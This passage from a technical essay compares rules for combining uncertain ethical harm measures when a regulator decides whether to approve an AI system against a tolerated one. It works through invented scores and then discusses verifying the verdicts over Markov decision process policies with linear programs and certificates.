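Szabo and colleagues argue that the different orders of magnitude cannot simply be "normalised away", because they represent the strength of each theory's verdict. They cite the prohibition of torture in international law, which no benefit can override. If deontology's scores were a thousand times larger, normalization would still give the same result, so the robot would be ignoring the stakes.

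This objection succeeds if −10,000 expresses a real comparison with utilitarianism's −1, because normalization then discards information. If someone chose the number only to indicate that the duty is very strict, normalization discards no real comparison, and the robot's first decision was as arbitrary as its second. Szabo and colleagues call the deontological figures a "numerical proxy" for the force of an obligation, which makes it hard to know why they should be 10,000 and not 100.

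Fixed scaling restores some sensitivity to stakes, but also some fanaticism. Suppose a candidate is two standard deviations better than the tolerated system on a measure with 99% credence. It will still fail if it is more than 198 standard deviations worse on a measure with 1% credence, since 0.99 × 2 = 0.01 × 198. The opposite danger, approving a candidate because of an implausible measure, is smaller when harm has a true zero, because a candidate can improve on the tolerated system by at most that system's full score but can be worse by any amount. (Both points are derivations.) This asymmetry is probably desirable in a safety check.

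### Credences that vary with context

All the rules so far keep a theory's credence the same for every option. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue that an agent should adjust its credences to the situation. For example, a robot with little computing power cannot forecast consequences well, so it should rely less on theories that need those forecasts.

The robot is now in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. Under act utilitarianism, which evaluates each act by its consequences, the left room scores 1 and the right room scores 0. Under two-level utilitarianism, which uses rules where it has them and consequences otherwise, the left room scores 4 and the right room scores 3. Both theories rank the left room higher.

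The robot begins with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in the two theories. It multiplies each credence by a reliability factor, 0.1 for a judgement based on calculation and 1 for one based on a rule, and rescales the results to sum to one. Both theories require calculating the value of saving the insulin, so the robot's credences for the left room do not change. For the right room, two-level utilitarianism has a simple rule about saving lives, so the robot's credence in it rises from 0.4 to 0.87.

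| | Credence for left room | Score of left room | Credence for right room | Score of right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot goes right, against the preference of both theories. This violates the weak Pareto condition, which even critics of Arrow's other conditions usually accept. Szabo and Modgil prove that this violation can arise whenever context can move the credences for each option to any values and the combining rule responds enough to such changes, as expected choiceworthiness does.

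They compare the result with Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the pooled data. In their account of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, every department admitted women at a higher rate than men, yet the university overall admitted men at a higher rate because more women had applied to the departments that rejected most applicants. In the robot's case, the theories correspond to departments and the credences to the shares of applicants. The right room gets most of its weight from the theory that gives high scores, and the left room from the theory that gives low ones.

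Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation shows the limits of methods that ignore context and is not a problem. The comparison with Berkeley could equally support the opposite conclusion. The department figures there better showed how each department treated women, and the pooled figure was misleading because it also reflected where people had applied. By analogy, the robot should trust the theories' shared preference for the left room.

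The result also depends on where each theory places its zero. Adding 1 to both of act utilitarianism's scores leaves its preference between the rooms exactly as strong as before. But the totals become 2.8 for the left room and 2.74 for the right, so the robot now goes left. With equal credences for both options, an added constant cancels out, but here it does not. (This calculation is derived.)

A harm measure can be more reliable for some systems than for others, but a regulator who makes similar adjustments for this can let a worse system pass. Suppose the tolerated system has normalized harm scores of 10 and 2, with equal credences, for a total of 6. A candidate scores 11 and 3, which is worse on both measures. If the regulator distrusts the first measure for this candidate and reduces that measure's credence to 0.1, the candidate's total is 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.8, and it passes. It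 would be safer to keep the credences the same for both systems and use a cautious upper estimate wherever a score is unreliable.

Disagreement about facts causes a related difficulty. Economists already knew that the Pareto principle leads to an impossibility when people maximize expected utility but have different beliefs about what is likely. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2025) extends this result to people whose beliefs are imprecise. A planner who combines their preferences must ignore some of them unless everyone considers the same probability distribution the most plausible, and even a slight difference causes the problem. A regulator would face the same obstacle if the advocates of each harm measure also supplied their own forecasts of what an AI system will do. She can avoid it by scoring every measure on a single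 world model, but the advocates then have to accept forecasts they may not believe.

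## One candidate system judged under six rules

Even when every harm measure uses the same forecasts, the regulator still has to choose a rule for combining the measures. The example below shows the effect of that choice on a single set of invented scores. It keeps the original pair, candidate X and tolerated system T, and adds four more systems. All the results are calculated from these scores.

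| System | Welfare loss | Rights violations per thousand sessions |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 10 |
| Q | 15 | 1 |
| X (candidate) | 16 | 2 |
| T (tolerated) | 23 | 0 |
| S | 26 | 8 |
| R | 40 | 9 |

The reference set consists of all six systems, and X passes a rule if it ranks no worse than T under that rule. X has 7 fewer units of welfare loss than T but 2 more violations. The regulator begins with a credence of one half in each measure. Equal credences halve both sides of every comparison, so the steps below omit them.

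### Six verdicts

The **union check** uses T's scores, 23 and 0, as the limits. X is within the first limit but exceeds the second by 2, so it fails.

**Range normalization.** Welfare loss ranges from 0 to 40 and violations from 0 to 10. X's advantage on welfare loss is 7/40 = 0.175 and its disadvantage on violations is 2/10 = 0.2, so X fails.

**Variance normalization.** The averages are 20 for welfare loss and 5 for violations. The squared distances from the average sum to 400 + 25 + 16 + 9 + 36 + 400 = 886 for welfare loss and 25 + 16 + 9 + 25 + 9 + 16 = 100 for violations. Dividing each sum by six and taking the square root gives standard deviations of 12.15 and 4.08. X's advantage is now 7/12.15 = 0.58 and its disadvantage is 2/4.08 = 0.49, so it passes.

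**Borda scores.** On welfare loss, three systems are more harmful than X and two are less harmful, so X scores 1. Two systems are more harmful than T and three are less harmful, so T scores −1. On violations, X scores 1 and T scores 5, because every other system is more harmful than T. X fails because its total is 2 and T's is 4.

**Nash bargaining.** The disagreement point takes the worst score on each measure, (40, 10), which is the anti-utopia point of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt. X's gains over that point are 24 and 8, with a product of 192. T's gains are 17 and 10, with a product of 170, so X passes.

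**Proportional chances voting.** The welfare delegates vote to approve X and the rights delegates vote to refuse it, so X passes half the time. Newberry and Ord prefer a variant in which the option with the most votes wins. In that variant the vote is tied, and the regulator needs a tie-breaking rule.

### How much credence X needs

The verdicts change with the regulator's credences. Let w be her credence in the welfare measure, a the size of X's advantage on welfare after scaling, and b the size of its disadvantage on rights. X passes when wa ≥ (1 − w)b, so it begins to pass at

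w = b / (a + b)

The same formula works for bargaining if a and b are differences between logarithms: a = ln(24/17) = 0.345 and b = ln(10/8) = 0.223.

| Rule | Advantage a | Disadvantage b | Credence in welfare at which X begins to pass | Welfare units that one violation counts for, at equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining | 0.345 | 0.223 | 0.39 | 2.3 |
| Variance | 0.576 | 0.490 | 0.46 | 3.0 |
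| Range | 0.175 | 0.200 | 0.53 | 4.0 |
| Borda | 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 7.0 |
| Union check | – | – | never | no finite number |

The last column expresses each rule's result for this pair as an exchange rate. X and T tie at a rate of 3.5 units of welfare loss per violation, so X passes under the rules with a lower rate and fails under the others. For the Borda rule and bargaining, the rate applies only to this pair.

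Proportional chances voting has no switching point unless the option with the most votes wins, in which case the point is one half.

X fails under all four scoring rules when the credence in welfare is below 0.39 and passes under all four when it is at 0.67 or above. Between those figures, the verdict depends on the rule. A regulator with a credence of 0.6 would approve X under three of the four rules, and one with a credence of 0.4 would approve it only under bargaining.

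The switching point for bargaining assumes that the regulator must choose one system or the other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt normally allow lotteries between options, and they give a condition for when bargaining selects one option outright. Under that condition, bargaining selects T outright up to a credence of 0.33 in welfare and X from 0.46. Between those credences, the bargainers would prefer a lottery between the two systems.

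If its welfare loss stays at 16, X can pass at equal credence with up to about 2.9 violations per thousand sessions under bargaining, 2.3 under variance normalization and 1.75 under range normalization. It would need fewer than one under the Borda rule, because it has to overtake Q, and none under the union check.

### Why the rules fall in this order

Range and variance normalization disagree because scores on the two measures are distributed differently. Welfare losses include two extreme scores, 0 and 40, with the other four systems between 15 and 26. Violations fall into two groups, with three systems at 0 to 2 and three at 8 to 10. MacAskill and colleagues call these patterns "outlier" and "bipolar", and Sophie's two theories showed the same contrast. The welfare range is 3.3 standard deviations, while the rights range is 2.4. Compared with dividing by the standard deviation, dividing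 by the range therefore shrinks X's welfare advantage more than its rights disadvantage.

With n equally weighted systems, the range is always between 2 and √(2n) standard deviations, so the exchange rates under these two rules can differ by a factor of at most √(n/2). For six systems the limit is 1.73, and the actual factor here is 1.34. For 50 systems the limit is 5, which leaves much more room for conflicting verdicts.

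Equalizing the average deviation from the median makes one violation count for 2.4 units of welfare loss. Equalizing the mean absolute difference makes it count for 3.0, almost the same as equalizing variance. X would pass at either rate. These results fit those in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, where variance and the mean absolute difference give similar results and the deviation from the median gives a bipolar theory the least weight.

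Bargaining and range normalization use the same end points here, because on each measure the best score is 0 and the worst is the disagreement point. As fractions of the largest possible gain, X's gains are 0.6 on welfare and 0.8 on rights, and T's are 0.425 and 1. The range rule in effect adds these fractions, and T wins by 1.425 to 1.4. Bargaining multiplies them, and X wins by 0.48 to 0.425. Multiplication favours X because its gains are more balanced, while T has the best possible score on rights but has used up more than half of its welfare allowance.

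The Borda verdict depends on Q. No system lies between X and T on welfare loss, so X's advantage of 7 units puts it one place ahead. Q lies between them on violations, so a difference of 2 puts X two places behind.

One might object that Q, with scores of (15, 1), is almost a copy of X and should not count as a full system. MacAskill and colleagues would handle copies by dividing one system's weight between them. If X and Q share a weight of one fifth and the other four systems have one fifth each, X still fails, scoring 0.6 to T's 0.8, although the credence it needs to pass falls from 0.67 to 0.63. At equal credence, X falls short of T by twice Q's weight, so it fails unless Q's weight is zero.

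None of these rules is lenient or strict in general. If X were the tolerated system and T the candidate, every comparison between them would reverse, so the range and Borda rules would pass T, while variance normalization and bargaining would fail it. Only the union check would reject the candidate either way.

The verdicts under the range and variance rules can also be reversed. Suppose X and T keep their scores, but the other four systems score (0, 1), (0, 10), (30, 1) and (30, 2). Welfare loss scores are now bunched at both ends, and violations have a single outlier. X passes under the range rule, with 7/30 = 0.23 against 2/10 = 0.2, but fails under variance normalization, with 7/12.59 = 0.56 against 2/3.35 = 0.60.

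### Changing only the reference set

In the next table, X and T keep their scores and only the other systems change. Each figure is the credence in the welfare measure at which X begins to pass, so X passes at equal credence wherever the figure is 0.50 or lower. The bargaining column uses the worst scores on each list as the disagreement point.

| Reference set | Range | Variance | Borda | Bargaining |
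|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six systems | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Without R | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Without Q | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| With a seventh system at (100, 5) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

Removing R reduces the range of welfare losses from 40 to 26. X's advantage under the range rule then rises to 7/26 = 0.27, which exceeds its disadvantage of 0.2, so X passes. R is more harmful than both X and T on both measures, so no rule here would have approved it, yet its presence made X fail. X would also pass, with an exact tie, if R stayed on the market and R's developer reduced R's welfare loss from 40 to 35.

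Removing Q ties X and T at 4 each under the Borda rule, so X passes. Q is less harmful than X on both measures. X gains approval because a safer product was removed, which is hard to defend as a safety policy.

Adding a system at (100, 5) raises the standard deviation of welfare losses to 30.2 and lowers that of violations to 3.8. Under variance normalization, X then fails because its advantage on welfare losses falls to 0.23 and its disadvantage on violations rises to 0.53. Adding a less extreme system at (40, 5), which is no worse than R on either measure, would also make X fail, with an advantage of 0.528 and a disadvantage of 0.529.

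Adding the seventh system also changes the Borda rule from the strictest of the four rules to the most lenient, because the new system is more harmful than both X and T on both measures and so leaves the number of places between them unchanged.

A regulator who sets the disagreement point herself can change the bargaining verdict without changing the list. If she relaxes the welfare limit from 40 to 60, X's product becomes 44 × 8 = 352 and T's becomes 37 × 10 = 370, so X fails. The verdict changes at a limit of 51. The more generous limit hurts X, the candidate with less welfare loss, because T's gain on welfare more than doubles, from 17 to 37, which makes X's advantage of 7 units proportionally smaller.

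Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's proposal to ignore dominated options would remove some of this sensitivity. Only P, Q and T are undominated on the original list, so adding or removing R would have no effect. X would then pass under the range rule, by 7/23 = 0.30 to 0.2, but would still fail under the Borda rule, by −2 to 0, because Q stays on the list.

The proposal works badly for bargaining in this example. The worst scores among P, Q and T are 23 and 10, so T has no gain on welfare and its product is zero. X passes, but so would a system at (22, 9), which has one unit less welfare loss than T but nine more violations. A disagreement point that works for choosing among several options can make the test very weak when T is the standard.

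Even with fixed scaling, someone has to choose the list. Four regulators could each adopt a different row of the table as their fixed list, and developers who understood this would have a reason to lobby over which systems the list includes.

### What one example can establish

The example shows that the choice between these rules is not just a technical detail, and that a verdict on X and T can depend on other systems as well as on X, T and the credences. Given the results of Arrow and Sen, that dependence is not peculiar to these numbers. Stuart Armstrong notes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that a normalization that respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator is not immune to lying, which for a regulator would mean misreported scores.

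The example is no guide to how often the rules disagree, because X was an easy place to find disagreement. At equal credence it is close to the boundary under every scoring rule. The totals for all six systems show how unusual it is:

| System | Range (lower is better) | Variance (lower is better) | Borda (higher is better) | Bargaining (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.00 | −0.42 | 0 | 0 |
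| Q | 0.48 | −1.39 | 6 | 225 |
| X | 0.60 | −1.06 | 2 | 192 |
| T | 0.58 | −0.98 | 4 | 170 |
| S | 1.45 | 1.23 | −4 | 28 |
| R | 1.90 | 2.63 | −8 | 0 |

If each of the other five systems applied for approval, all four rules would pass Q and fail P, S and R. They would disagree only about X. The four rules order 12 of the 15 pairs of systems the same way. The exceptions are X and T, P and S, and P and R. Bargaining ranks S above P and ties P with R because P is at the limit for violations, so its perfect welfare score has no effect. The union check differs from the four rules more often because it also rejects Q for its single violation.

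We can't infer anything about real systems from these proportions, because the scores are invented. MacAskill and colleagues similarly warn, about their own thought experiments, that the cases philosophers think of may not be representative. A rule that handles those cases well may fail badly elsewhere, so they also look for general properties.

Estimating how often the choice of rule matters would require scoring a large sample of real systems and repeating the comparison over a plausible range of credences. The result would depend heavily on how correlated the two measures are, because the rules can disagree only when a candidate is better on one measure and worse on the other. Such conflicts arise easily in the constructed list, where the correlation is only 0.05. They would be rarer if systems that cause large welfare losses also tend to violate rights.

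## What a verifier can check under each rule

In the six-system example, every score was a known number, so each verdict took a few lines of arithmetic. A verifier usually has only a world model, in which the harm depends on what the system does.

The standard model of this kind is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A policy gives the probability that the system takes each action in each state. If the verifier knows the policy exactly, each harm measure has a single expected value and every rule is easy to apply. Developers rarely know the policy of a large neural network in that form, so a cautious verifier considers every policy that the model allows.

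*Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) distinguishes two tasks, and the difference matters a great deal for bargaining. Model checking usually checks whether all policies meet a requirement, while controller synthesis checks whether at least one does. A regulator deciding on approval needs an answer for all policies, but a developer looking for an acceptable design needs only one policy that meets the requirement.

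### Expected harm is linear

One can describe a policy by how often it leads the system to take each action in each state. Let f(q, a) be the long-run share of steps in which the system is in state q and takes action a, with later steps discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. These shares cannot be negative, and for every state q they satisfy

Σₐ f(q, a) = (1 − γ) · p₀(q) + γ · Σ P(q | q′, a′) · f(q′, a′)

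where p₀(q) is the probability of starting in q, and the last sum runs over all the ways of arriving there. The conditions are linear, so the possible lists of shares form a polytope, a solid with flat faces in many dimensions. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, use this polytope as the set of options over which people with different goals vote. Every point in it corresponds to a policy.

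If hᵢ(q, a) is the harm that measure i assigns to taking action a in state q, the policy's expected harm is

Hᵢ(f) = Σ f(q, a) · hᵢ(q, a)

This is a linear function of the shares, so its highest value occurs at a corner of the polytope, where the system never randomizes. A model with 100 states and two actions in each can have 2¹⁰⁰ policies that never randomize, but linear programming, the standard technique for maximizing a linear function under linear constraints, finds the worst one without listing them.

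### Range, variance and the union check

Under fixed scaling, the range or standard deviation of each measure is a published number kᵢ. Every policy passes if

max Σ (wᵢ / kᵢ) · Hᵢ(f) ≤ Σ (wᵢ / kᵢ) · hᵢ(T)

where the maximum is over the whole polytope. The left side is one linear program and the right side is a constant. Forejt and colleagues note that an expected weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the expectations, so a verifier can merge the harm measures into one before it starts and then use ordinary single-measure software.

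Suppose a candidate handles ordinary and sensitive sessions, and can be careful or direct in each. In ordinary sessions, careful handling adds 12 to its average welfare loss and 0 to its violations per thousand sessions, while direct handling adds 9 and 1. In sensitive sessions, careful handling adds 10 and 0, and direct handling adds 7 and 1. The weights come from the original list of six systems with equal credences, so one violation counts for 4 units of welfare loss under the range rule and 2.98 under variance normalization. The product uses the earlier disagreement point, (40, 10).

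| Ordinary sessions | Sensitive sessions | Scores | Range total | Variance total | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | (22, 0) | 22 | 22 | 180 |
| Careful | Direct | (19, 1) | 23 | 21.98 | 189 |
| Direct | Careful | (19, 1) | 23 | 21.98 | 189 |
| Direct | Direct | (16, 2) | 24 | 21.95 | 192 |
| Tolerated system T | | (23, 0) | 23 | 23 | 170 |

Under the range rule, the verifier compares 12 with 9 + 4 = 13 for ordinary sessions and 10 with 7 + 4 = 11 for sensitive ones. The worst total is 13 + 11 = 24, so the candidate fails. Under variance normalization, the worst choices are 12 and 10, which total 22, so the candidate passes. With a hundred kinds of session, the verifier would make only a hundred comparisons, even though the number of policies would be astronomical.

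A regulator who is unsure of her credences can also get a verdict for a whole interval of them. For any one policy, the difference between its total and T's changes linearly with the credence in the welfare measure. If every policy passes at a credence of 0.4 and again at 0.6, every policy passes at all values in between. Two linear programs are enough. (This is a derivation.)

The union check requires every policy to respect every limit, so a verifier can check each limit separately, with one linear program per measure. Here the highest welfare loss is 22, within T's limit of 23, but the highest number of violations is 2, so the candidate fails. A developer looking for one policy within all the limits cannot check them separately, because one policy might satisfy only the welfare limit and another only the rights limit.

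### Finding trade-offs and proving the answer

*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) solves the developer's problem for probabilities of events. Given a minimum probability for each of several desired events, its algorithm decides whether one policy can achieve all the minimums, and constructs such a policy if it exists. The running time is polynomial in the size of the model. The policy may need randomization and memory of earlier steps.

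The simplest example has three actions. The first leads to event P₁ with probability 0.6 and never to P₂, the second leads to P₂ with probability 0.8 and never to P₁, and the third leads to each with probability 0.5. Randomizing evenly between the first and third gives P₁ a probability of 0.55 and P₂ a probability of 0.25. The Pareto curve consists of all the results for which no policy can improve one event's probability without worsening another's.

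An exact description of that curve can be very long. Etessami and colleagues construct models with n states and two events whose curves have at least n^(c log n) corners, for some positive constant c, which grows faster than any polynomial in n. They also show how to compute an approximate curve such that every achievable result is at most a factor of 1 + ε better, on each event, than some point on the approximate curve. This takes time polynomial in the size of the model and in 1/ε.

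Forejt and colleagues sped up such calculations by optimizing one weighted sum after another with value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate for each state. On their benchmarks, this was up to 150 times faster than earlier methods based on linear programming. *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) extends reasoning about several objectives to programs with infinitely many states. In finite models, some policy achieves each result on the curve, but in these programs a series of policies can get closer and closer to a result that no policy achieves.

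#### Certificates

A verifier can contain errors. According to *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (2025), current multi-objective tools give inconsistent results on a class of models called non-contracting. One remedy is for the tool to produce a certificate, a short proof that a much simpler program can check.

In the two-session example, the certificate for the pass under variance normalization is the pair of numbers 12 and 10. The checker confirms that 12 is at least as large as both options for ordinary sessions (12 and 11.98), that 10 is at least as large as both options for sensitive ones (10 and 9.98), and that their sum is at most 23. The check doesn't depend on how the numbers were found. For a larger model, the certificate has one number per state, and the checker tests one inequality for each action in each state.

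*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) gives certificates for whether some policy, or every policy, meets requirements on long-run averages or on the probabilities of reaching or avoiding certain states. The certificates are based on Farkas' lemma, a theorem that a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when a related set has one. A solution to the related set therefore proves that the original set has none. Computing a certificate by linear programming takes polynomial time.

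One of their certificates relates directly to exchange rates. It proves that every policy respects at least one of several limits by giving non-negative weights and showing that the weighted sum of the probabilities never exceeds the weighted sum of the limits. The regulator's weighted check has the same form, except that she chooses the weights beforehand. If a candidate passes it, none of its policies is more harmful than T on every measure.

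*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) goes further by providing a certificate checker that its developers proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs. The certificates cover a single expected reward. When the weights are constants, the weighted aggregate is also a single expected reward, so the certificates should apply to range and variance normalization under fixed scaling without new theory.

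### When the candidate changes the scale

Recomputed scaling removes the constants. Suppose n other systems have an average score μ and variance σ² on some measure. Adding a candidate with expected harm H changes the variance to

n/(n + 1) · σ² + n/(n + 1)² · (H − μ)²

The candidate's harm now appears in the numerator of its normalized score and under a square root in the denominator. The total is no longer linear, so a single linear program cannot find the worst policy.

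The rule also stops being monotone, meaning that more harm can improve the verdict. Suppose a candidate with no welfare loss takes X's place on the list of six, and the regulator has 64% credence in the welfare measure. The candidate's weighted advantage on welfare is 0.64 × 1.61 = 1.03. With 25 violations per thousand sessions, its weighted disadvantage on rights is 0.36 × 3.05 = 1.10, and it fails. With 100 violations the disadvantage falls to 0.36 × 2.83 = 1.02, and it passes. The extra violations increase the standard deviation so much that each one counts for less. (These figures are derived from the list.)

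Verification is easier if the reference set contains all the policies in the candidate's own model and the regulator uses the range rule. Two linear programs per measure find the lowest and highest expected harm, which then serve as constants. Alamdari and colleagues rescale their agents' rewards this way.

#### Specifications that compare policies

Recomputed scaling seems natural to express as a hyperproperty, a requirement that compares several sets of runs, possibly under different policies. Checking general probabilistic hyperproperties of Markov decision processes (MDPs) is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can decide every case. Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, identify a class that algorithms can check, often in polynomial time.

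One of their examples is a trick for getting a fair result from a biased coin. You toss it twice, use the first result if the two differ, and otherwise start again. If the bias can vary between 0.59 and 0.61 from toss to toss, their software confirms that the two outcomes may not be equally likely, but that their probabilities differ by at most 0.1.

Formulas in this class compare sums of probabilities with constant weights, so they can express a weighted check even when T's policy is also uncertain. The regulator could require that no policy of the candidate have a higher weighted probability of harm than any policy of T, provided that one model contains both systems and each measure is the probability of an event. The verifier can check this in polynomial time if the number of different harmful events is fixed.

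Recomputed range or variance normalization falls outside the class in general. A standard deviation that depends on the policies is not a constant, and multiplying out the fractions produces products of unknown probabilities. Gerlach and colleagues also exclude formulas that mix "for every policy" with "there is a policy", such as the requirement that for every policy of the candidate T have one at least as harmful. With constant weights and separate policies, though, that requirement only compares two maximums, so two linear programs would settle it. (The application to harm scores is a derivation.)

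### Borda scores with a list of systems

With a fixed list, the candidate's Borda score on a measure depends only on which reference systems it is level with and which it exceeds. A programmer can represent each comparison by a variable b that must be 0 or 1. To search for a policy that fails, she adds the constraint

Hᵢ(f) ≥ hᵢ(r) − M · (1 − b)

for each measure i and reference system r, where M is a very large number. If b is 1, the policy must be at least as harmful as r. If b is 0, the constraint has no effect. A second variable records whether the policy is strictly more harmful, and each variable set to 1 costs the candidate one point on that measure. The solver looks for the policy with the lowest credence-weighted score. If that score is at least T's, every policy passes. Baier and colleagues use the same "big-M" device to find small certificates.

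Two measures and six reference systems require 24 such variables. The problem is then a mixed-integer linear program, which can take exponential time to solve in the worst case, although solvers often handle small ones quickly. In the two-session example, the fully careful policy scores 5 against the list and the fully direct one scores 2. T scores 4, so the candidate fails.

When there are few measures, the verifier can do without the zero-one variables. Six reference systems with different scores leave 13 possible positions on each measure, six of them level with a system and seven above, below or between them. For two measures there are 169 combinations. The verifier takes each combination whose Borda score would be too low and asks, as Etessami and colleagues do, whether some policy can be at least that harmful on both measures at once. The method is polynomial for a fixed number of measures,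 but five measures would already mean 13⁵, or about 370,000, combinations. (This encoding is a derivation.)

#### Ranking against every possible policy

Alamdari and colleagues need no list because they compare a policy with all the others in its model. A policy's rank on each measure is the fraction of the polytope's volume made up of worse policies. Its Borda score is the sum of these ranks. Changing a measure's unit or zero point doesn't affect the score.

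Some related voting rules are provably hard to compute. Plurality, which picks the policy that is best for the largest number of agents, is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time. Even getting within a factor of about √n of the best result for n agents is hard. Another rule lets each agent approve any policy that ranks above a fraction α of the polytope. For α up to 1/e, about 37%, there is always a policy that every agent approves, and it is easy to find one. For α above 7/8, finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard.

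The complexity of the volumetric Borda rule is an open question, although Alamdari and colleagues suspect it is NP-hard too. As a policy's value to an agent rises, its rank rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Adding several of these S-shaped curves can create many separate peaks. If the best policy lies on the upper, flattening part of every curve, the problem is convex and therefore tractable. Otherwise, Alamdari and colleagues estimate the volumes by random sampling, round each agent's value to steps of size ε, and solve a mixed-integer program with 1/ε zero-one variables per agent. The result is at least as good as the best score for rounded values, but it may be less than 1 − ε times the true maximum.

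Ranking policies by volume brings back the problem of clones in a safety check. Suppose a system has one state and two actions, one harmless and one harmful. A policy that randomizes evenly between them ranks above half of all policies. If the modeller lists the harmful action twice under different names, the same policy ranks above three-quarters of them (a derived figure). Choosing the reference systems therefore means choosing how finely to describe the actions. The candidate's policies must also make up only part of the polytope, because the worst policy in the model always ranks last and a check of every policy would always fail.

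### Why bargaining is easy to satisfy and hard to prove

A developer can find the policy with the highest Nash product efficiently. With dᵢ as the disagreement point, she maximizes

Σ wᵢ · log(dᵢ − Hᵢ(f))

over the polytope. The function is concave, shaped like a dome, so any local peak is also the overall maximum.

In *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026) provide software for nearly this task. They study when a self-driving car should switch from a learned controller to a simpler one after a delay. Their "convex query" finds a policy that respects hard limits on some quantities and minimizes a smooth, bowl-shaped loss to within a chosen error. The negative of the logarithmic sum is such a loss wherever all gains are positive. It becomes infinite at the disagreement point, so the developer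 would have to set the hard limits to keep every gain slightly above zero and extend the function smoothly beyond those limits.

The algorithm can return a lottery that selects one of several policies at random. The convex query uses average gains, so it cannot require a compromise in every run.

To approve a system, the regulator needs the lowest product over all policies, not the highest. The product is shaped like a dome over the polytope, so its lowest point is at a corner, and there may be exponentially many corners to examine. The verifier also cannot choose the worst action for each state separately. In the two-session example, one violation counts for 18/10 = 1.8 units of welfare loss when the system is fully careful and 24/8 = 3 when it is fully direct, so the effect of being direct in ordinary sessions depends on what the system does in sensitive ones.

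The literature supports the claim that this is hard, with qualifications. Boveroux, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Linear Programs with Parametric Constraint Matrices*, build on Matsui's theorem that minimizing the product of two linear functions over a polytope is NP-hard. However, Matsui's polytopes are not those of Markov decision processes, and his construction uses enormous numbers, such as p = n^(n⁴), which has 437 digits when n = 5. Boveroux and colleagues also found that an NP-hard problem need not be slow to solve in practice. They translated Matsui's problem into a search for the lowest value of a linear program with one adjustable parameter, and solved problems of this type quickly on standard benchmarks.

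For Markov decision processes with many harm measures, proving bargaining scores for all policies is at least as hard as max-cut, a well-known NP-hard problem. Max-cut asks for a division of a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Let each point be a state in which the system chooses a group, and let x be the probability that it chooses the second. For each link between points u and v, define two harm measures, suitably scaled, as 1 + xᵤ − xᵥ and 1 − xᵤ + xᵥ. Set the disagreement point at 3 for both, so that each gain is 3 minus the harm. A link between groups then gives gains of 1 and 3, whose product is 3, while a link within a group gives gains of 2 and 2, whose product is 4. The policy with the lowest overall product is therefore the best division, so a fast method of proving the scores would also solve max-cut.

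The same network makes the Borda check hard. If one reference system scores 1.6 on every measure, each link between groups puts exactly one measure above 1.6, so the lowest Borda score again gives the best division. These arguments need two measures for every link, so they don't show how hard exact bargaining checks are with only two or three measures.

### Combining separate proofs

If a regulator has already proved, for each measure i, that no policy's harm exceeds uᵢ, she can apply the chosen rule to an imaginary system that scores exactly uᵢ on each measure. If this system passes and the rule is monotone, every real policy passes too. Under fixed scaling, the range, variance, Borda and bargaining scores are all monotone, though for bargaining the regulator must first check that the bounds respect the bargaining limits. Recomputed variance normalization is not monotone, as the candidate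 with 100 violations showed, so this method would be unsound for it.

This test can reject acceptable systems, because there may be no single policy that reaches all the bounds. In the two-session example, the bounds are 22 and 2. An imaginary system that reaches both has a variance total of 27.95 and a product of 18 × 8 = 144, so it fails under both rules, although every real policy passes under both.

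One more linear proof fixes this for bargaining. In the example, H_W + 3H_R never exceeds 22, where H_W is expected welfare loss and H_R is expected violations. This bound and the separate ones limit the scores to a region whose most harmful corners are (22, 0) and (16, 2), where the products are 180 and 192, both above T's 170. The lowest product in such a region is always at a corner, so three linear programs are enough to prove that every policy passes. More measures or more complicated trade-offs would require more bounds.

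There is also a systematic version for any monotone rule. The verifier computes an approximate Pareto curve of the worst combinations of harm, increases every score on it by a factor of 1 + ε, and applies the rule to each resulting point. If all the points pass, so does every policy. A smaller ε makes the test less cautious but slower. For a fixed number of measures the time remains polynomial, even under bargaining, and the cost is that some acceptable systems close to the threshold will fail. (The methods in this part are derivations.)

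If T's harm is also uncertain, the threshold should use a proven lower bound on it, because an overestimate would make the test too lenient.

### The effect of measurement error

A proof about a model still relies on measured quantities, such as how often a type of answer violates a right, and these measurements can be wrong. Under range or variance normalization with fixed scaling, a measurement error changes the total in proportion to its size. If each measure could be wrong by up to eᵢ, the weighted total could be wrong by up to Σ (wᵢ / kᵢ) · eᵢ, where wᵢ is the measure's weight and kᵢ is its scaling constant. The regulator can subtract this amount from the threshold as a safety margin.

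Errors in the reference scores affect the weights instead. Adding one unit to R's welfare loss of 40 increases the range by 2.5% and the standard deviation by about 2.3%. With a longer list, the standard deviation would usually change less, but the range would still depend entirely on the two extreme systems. Every verifier uses the weights the regulator publishes, so these errors make the exchange rate harder to justify but not harder to check.

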